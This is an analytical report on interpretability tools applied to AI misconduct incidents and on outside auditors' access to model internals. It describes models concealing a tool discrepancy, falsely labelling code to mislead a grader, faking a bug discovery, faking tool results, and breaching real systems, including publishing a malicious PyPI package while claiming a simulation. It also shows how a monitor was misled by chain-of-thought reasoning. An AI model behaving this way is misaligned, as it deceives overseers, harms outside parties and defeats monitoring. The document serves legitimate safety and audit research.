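In another test of Opus 4.6, a user asked the model to work out a sum using a tool that runs code. The instructions said that users couldn't see the tool's output and that the model must report results accurately. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention that the tool had returned a different number.

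The model would have given the same reply whether it had misread the output, had noticed the error and redone the sum, or had decided to hide the discrepancy.

According to the NLA's descriptions, the model had computed 491 before it called the tool, and later went back to that number instead of using the tool's result. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think the model noticed the mismatch as it wrote and had not planned to deceive.

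They checked the first part with an attribution graph. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the problem, and a feature for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's output. Both affected the answer, but the features for 91 affected it more. The graph is good confirmation because it comes from a different method and traces influence on the answer itself.

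The graph doesn't establish what the model intended. In a case from the same audit, the model silently replaced a tool's wrong output with the correct value. The Jacobian lens showed "hiding" before the output arrived and "secret" immediately afterwards. "Hiding" may only reflect the instruction that tool outputs are private. "Secret" is stronger evidence that thoughts of concealment arose before the model answered.

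### A false label in a script

While Anthropic was training Claude Mythos Preview, the model received a programming task with an instruction not to use macros, which are shortcuts for longer pieces of code. It used them anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True" at the top of its script.

The script showed that the model had broken the rule and that the label was false, but it was less clear why the label was there. The model might have written it first, while planning to comply, and forgotten to change it. Although the model never mentioned a grader in anything it wrote, the NLA's descriptions suggested that it was thinking about a program that would grade its work and saw the label as a way to mislead that program.

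The evidence for this explanation is much weaker than in the other two cases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues follow it with their experiment on rewards for even numbers, but that experiment used Opus 4.6 on an artificial prompt. The experiment makes it more credible that an NLA can detect thoughts about rewards, but it doesn't test whether Mythos Preview had such thoughts when it wrote the label. Researchers could test this by giving the model the task again and telling it that only a human colleague would read the code. If the label was meant for an automatic grader, it should appear less often.

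Sometimes what the model writes next confirms an internal reading. Someone at Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to find a bug in the core of an operating system, and it failed. It then decided to insert a bug and present it as a discovery. The Jacobian lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course and "fake" on the verb "add", before any word connected with deception appeared in its text. The rest of the transcript shows that the reading was correct, but anyone reading the full chain of thought would have discovered the deception a moment later. Such cases are most useful as evidence that the lens can be trusted when the deception never appears in the text.

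### What Claude believed when it broke into real systems

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. Anthropic said at the time that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation.

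In September Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth incident and withdrew that explanation. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed. One worry about blackmail tests is that a model will behave well because it recognises that the situation is fake. In these incidents the situation was real, but two of the models called it fake and did harm.

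In the incident that most concerned Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Throughout the incident, the model wrote in its chain of thought that it was in a simulation. Anthropic used several methods to investigate whether this belief was justified and whether it was sincere.

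| Method | Finding about Mythos 5 | Reads activations? |
|---|---|---|
| Show other copies of the model each tool result separately | They judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, compared with 1% in the original reasoning | No |
| Add signs of a real system just before the model commits to its plan, then rerun it | It said the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but went ahead about as often (roughly 45%) | No |
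| Tell the model that its answer to a follow-up question is private | It admitted possible harm 27% of the time, up from 13% | No |
| Compare activations with those that usually precede words such as "perhaps" | Signs of doubt at 11.6% of positions where the model called its surroundings simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text | Yes |
| Run an NLA on the chain of thought | Descriptions indicated that the surroundings were real at 44 of 234 actions (19%) where the model called them simulated | Yes |
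| Run an NLA on answers that denied any harm | Repeated signs of rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) | Yes |

The first two rows are enough to show that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased. It could recognise evidence of a real system when shown it alone, but during the incident it explained such evidence away, and stronger hints changed its statements more than its actions. Only an unambiguous message that it had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Anthropic needed the model and the full transcript to find this out, but not the activations.

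The readings offer evidence on whether Mythos 5 privately doubted what it wrote, which is harder to test from outside the model. In one case the model wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, while the NLA's description was that a real one had loaded. This could reflect a hidden belief about the world, but "real" could also mean that the page worked rather than showing an error message. It is hard to say whether 19% is high without knowing how often the NLA writes "real" when the model is in an actual simulation.

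Anthropic itself notes that the signs of rationalisation are hard to interpret. Some NLA descriptions contained the phrase "building a justification for continuing", but in those answers the model was openly arguing that its surroundings were simulated, and it would probably have continued if allowed to. The NLA may therefore have summarised the text without detecting any hidden motive.

A second incident involved an unreleased research model. Anthropic asked the model what it would do if it knew that its target was real. In 225 of 300 answers, the model said that it would not proceed, but in 210 of those it carried on anyway, usually on the grounds that the target was simulated. The NLA's output showed repeated signs of rationalisation in 10 of the 210. Anthropic found no reliable signs of rationalisation in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped.

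That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. Answers in which the model stops contain no argument for continuing, so an NLA that only summarised the text would show the same difference. There may also have been very few such answers. If they were only the 15 left over from the 225, a signal that occurs in 5% of answers would be absent from all 15 nearly half the time. Elsewhere in this model's reasoning, the NLA's output contained signs of rationalisation at one point, just after the model had established that its internet access was real. The internal tools gave no other evidence that it was hiding doubts.

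Anthropic calls the internal evidence on Mythos 5 inconclusive on its own, but "weakly suggestive" that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. Although it developed NLAs, the company placed more trust in the chain of thought and in answers to follow-up questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That judgement seems right for this case, because the readings agreed with the other evidence and the main conclusions would have been the same without them.

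Trusting the chain of thought was different from taking it at face value, which had been the mistake in July. An automatic monitor at Anthropic failed in the same way when the company ran it on the Mythos 5 transcript. With the chain of thought included, it flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because the talk of a simulation led it to classify them as harming nobody. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and left only the messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Written reasoning often helps a monitor, but here leaving it out worked better, and doing so required no access to activations either.

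### An investigation without the model

The same summer, OpenAI let outsiders investigate an incident in which its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The investigators were two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they had to work with during six days at OpenAI's offices:

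- about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw chains of thought, many of them millions of tokens long
- more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged
- conversations with nine OpenAI researchers

They could not query the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either.

The transcripts were good evidence for many of the questions OpenAI and METR had agreed on, such as which models took part, what instructions they had and the order of events. They were weaker evidence for why the agents acted as they did, because the investigators had the agents' written reasoning but no way to test it. The investigators could not use the methods that had changed Anthropic's view of Mythos 5, which were showing the model one piece of evidence at a time, changing a line and running it again,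 and asking it a question halfway through.

Near the end of the transcript of Anthropic's second incident, the research model recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of bounds and stopped. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. The original transcript had therefore recorded an unusual outcome, and someone who read only that transcript might conclude that the model respects real targets once it notices them. However, a model with many chances to stop might still have done so eventually.

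The record was also very large, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than the investigators could fully check. METR reports that the agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time. They also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, much as Anthropic's monitor had accepted Mythos 5's account. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had slanted the analysis.

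The investigators also could not take every line of the transcripts as a true record, because about 7% of them contained tool results that the agents had faked. The examples METR found were all small, obvious experiments, but more skilful forgeries would have been harder to spot.

Even with access to activations, the investigators would have had to use the text to decide where to look, because running an NLA on every token of such long transcripts would be impractical. At those points, an NLA or a lens could have offered clues about whether the agents' stated reasons were sincere, and edited reruns could have tested those clues. Both the readings and the reruns require running the model, but OpenAI had locked it away from its own staff as well as from METR.

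## Who gets access to a model's internals, and on what terms?

Outsiders such as METR can study the internals of a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private, only if the developer agrees or a law requires it to give them access.

### The case for white-box audits

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that rigorous audits need more than black-box access. They knew of no outside audit of a leading closed model that had gone much beyond that, and they feared that such limited access would become the norm. In 2021, while lobbying on the draft of the EU's AI Act, Google had argued that there would always be better ways to check a system than access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues think a weak audit can be worse than none, because it gives regulators and the public false confidence.

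An auditor with white-box access can use gradients to search for harmful prompts, and often finds strings of apparent nonsense that a person would almost never try. The auditor can also look for small changes to the activations that cause misbehaviour, which makes some failures easier to find. A model that withstands such changes may also be harder to break with ordinary inputs, though the evidence for that came mostly from image models.

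Auditors also need to fine-tune the model. Training on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo its safety training, so an auditor who tests only the finished model may miss harmful behavior that a thief or a customer could restore by fine-tuning.

Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see documents and data. With the developer's code and settings, auditors can avoid repeating weeks or months of work setting up a fine-tuning test. Internal test results help them choose what to test next. Researchers who searched widely used training datasets found hateful content and child abuse material that others had overlooked. Records can also show whether a developer knew about a problem and how it responded, which auditors could not learn by examining the model.

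### Which parts depend on interpretability?

The paper's most ambitious argument for white-box access is that auditors who understood a model's computations could find evidence that a failure does not exist, whereas black-box tests can only find existing failures. This argument has held up least well, because most of the internal tools tested since then have added little once an auditor could question the model well.

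In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) found that internal evidence can also make an audit report look better supported than it is. A small language model acted as the auditor and wrote reports on 60 passages of AI policy. In some runs it also received SAE features, logit-lens readings and similar evidence about how another model, Gemma 2 2B, had processed the passage. Human reviewers scored the reports from 1 to 5.

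| Evidence supplied with the passage | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected quotations and notes | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |

Yoo then gave the auditor internal evidence from a different passage, and the auditor cited almost as much of it as before. In 39 of the 60 cases, the auditor was largely right about the policy but seriously misused the evidence, and in only three of those did it warn that the evidence was weak.

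The passage itself contained the answers, so internal evidence could add little, and a stronger auditor might have noticed the mismatch. Internal evidence may therefore still be useful in audits of a model's behaviour, but the experiment does show that a regulator shouldn't judge an audit by how many activations its report cites.

The other arguments for access don't depend on interpreting activations. A gradient search produces a prompt that anyone can try, and a test score shows the effect of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning was the most useful technique in the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game. In Anthropic's first auditing game, all three teams that found the hidden objective used the training data.

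A developer can discover incidents it missed while preparing records for outsiders. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three hacking incidents that it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts. While gathering transcripts to share with METR in August, the company noticed a set that its search had overlooked, and found a fourth incident in it. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

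### Protecting the weights

Developers worry that auditors could leak a model's weights or the company's trade secrets. Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of protection.

The first is a restricted interface. Auditors submit a test, the developer's machines run it on the real model, and the auditors receive only the results. They could develop the test beforehand on a mock version of the model and data.

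An auditor could work out a model's weights even if they never leave the developer's machines, because some results reveal them indirectly. If an auditor sees that an activation is 2 and that its product with a weight is 0.6, the weight must be 0.3. With enough such products, the auditor could rebuild the model. But sharing a small subset of the weights would probably do little harm. Someone therefore has to judge individual requests, and Casper and colleagues suggest a process for settling developers' objections. They accept that nobody yet knows how to build an interface that is both secure and flexible enough for a rigorous audit.

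Auditors could have unrestricted access to a model if they worked in a secure room at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly sends inspectors to nuclear facilities.

The third protection is legal. Financial auditors accept confidentiality clauses, and US law requires them to avoid conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues argue that such duties could make an auditor no more likely to leak than an employee, and perhaps less likely, since AI companies regularly hire one another's researchers. Auditors would still add to the risk of leaks, but a few would add little at a company with many employees. This argument is a good answer to the claim that white-box audits are too dangerous to allow at all.

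### What EU law provides

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 92, it may evaluate a model to check whether the provider is complying, if the information it has requested is not enough, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole EU. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. If a provider refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

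Article 92 names two kinds of access, application programming interfaces (APIs) and source code, and adds "further appropriate technical means and tools". It doesn't mention weights, activations or gradients. An API may offer only black-box access. Source code, which Google had wanted to keep out of audits, describes how a model computes but doesn't contain the billions of weights it learned in training. The quoted phrase seems broad enough to cover an interface for white-box tests, though a provider might dispute that.

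The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific but voluntary. Providers can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter calls for evaluation teams to have adequate access to a model, which may include activations, gradients, logits and chains of thought where appropriate. The chapter also mentions access to the version of the model with the fewest safety measures, and to information such as relevant training data and earlier test results.

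For outside evaluators who help monitor a model after its release, the chapter lists access to the most capable versions on the market, the versions with the fewest safety measures, and those versions' chains of thought, but not to activations. A provider could therefore give these evaluators everything listed without letting them use any tool that examines the model's internals.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

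The most detailed recent examples of outside access come from voluntary agreements between Anthropic and METR. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work for METR as "relatively lightweight". They relied solely on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions and asked only for minor changes.

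Five days before that review appeared, Anthropic had announced different terms for future work. It said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Сизов (2026) reports in a Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, that the team has roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

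In November METR published a third kind of study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team spent more than eleven weeks at the company and did the work of roughly two and a half full-time employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

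| Arrangement | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the misalignment section (20 October) | The internal risk report | Could veto the review or redact any part |
| Assessment of research speed (5 November) | The private risk report, about 15 interviews, and data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use | Could redact any non-public information |
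| Terms announced on 15 October | Company laptops, desks and internal tools, and conversations with staff | No veto; can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance |

The categories in the last row include customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. The November assessment allowed broader redactions, perhaps because METR had begun the work in August, two months before the announcement.

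METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most useful in reaching them. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which would make other experts want to examine it themselves.

The access still produced findings that the public version of Anthropic's report would not have supported. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the public version said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version said it was plausible that the factor exceeded 2 overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models carried a low risk of catastrophe but thought the models might already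 have crossed the company's early warning threshold. These disagreements came from documents, interviews and usage data, and settling them would not have required reading Claude's activations.

Outsiders have not been able to check METR's conclusions against the full evidence. A committee of the UK House of Commons asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment, but White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify and called it a trade-off. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a copy by 11 December and arguing that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the material, but not to withhold it from a committee that would keep it confidential. Byrne's argument is strong, since Anthropic had already trusted METR with the same information.

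### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. But bank examiners have legal authority, while METR has only an agreement. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), SE Gyges argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies. Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic announced the new terms. By giving up the veto, Anthropic answered part of the criticism, but it could still end the arrangement.

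Another problem is that Anthropic pays its own evaluators. In September it also hired the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

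Legislation could make access harder to withdraw. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a US law built on five principles: embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had described the evaluators' role in September. They would have continuing access like an employee's, check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its training processes and finished models.

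Access to training would let evaluators look for the source of a problem before the company releases a model. "Employee-like" is a vague standard, because many employees of an AI company presumably can't run experiments on its unreleased models. Legislators would need to specify whether evaluators can fine-tune a model, rerun it from the middle of a transcript and read its activations. It is also uncertain whether such a law would pass. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposals were received coldly outside Anthropic.

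### Models that anyone can download

Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model, record its activations, compute gradients and fine-tune it without negotiating for access, and the developer can't take the copy back. This is why many experiments on internal tools use Llama, Gemma or Qwen. But anyone can also train away the model's safeguards, so an auditor has to test what the model can do after someone has modified it.

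Some results from open models carry over to closed ones. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from gradient searches on open models. Researchers could check whether an attack transferred by trying the same prompt on the closed model.

A probe or NLA trained on Llama doesn't work on Claude, so researchers have to train and test a new one, and the results may differ. In one study of open models, for example, false claims in NLA descriptions became more common during training, but they didn't in Anthropic's study of Claude. Closed models may also have unfamiliar architectures, and the newest ones can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. A tool that works on an open model is worth trying on a closed one, but only the developer, or someone it gives access to the activations, can find out whether it works there.
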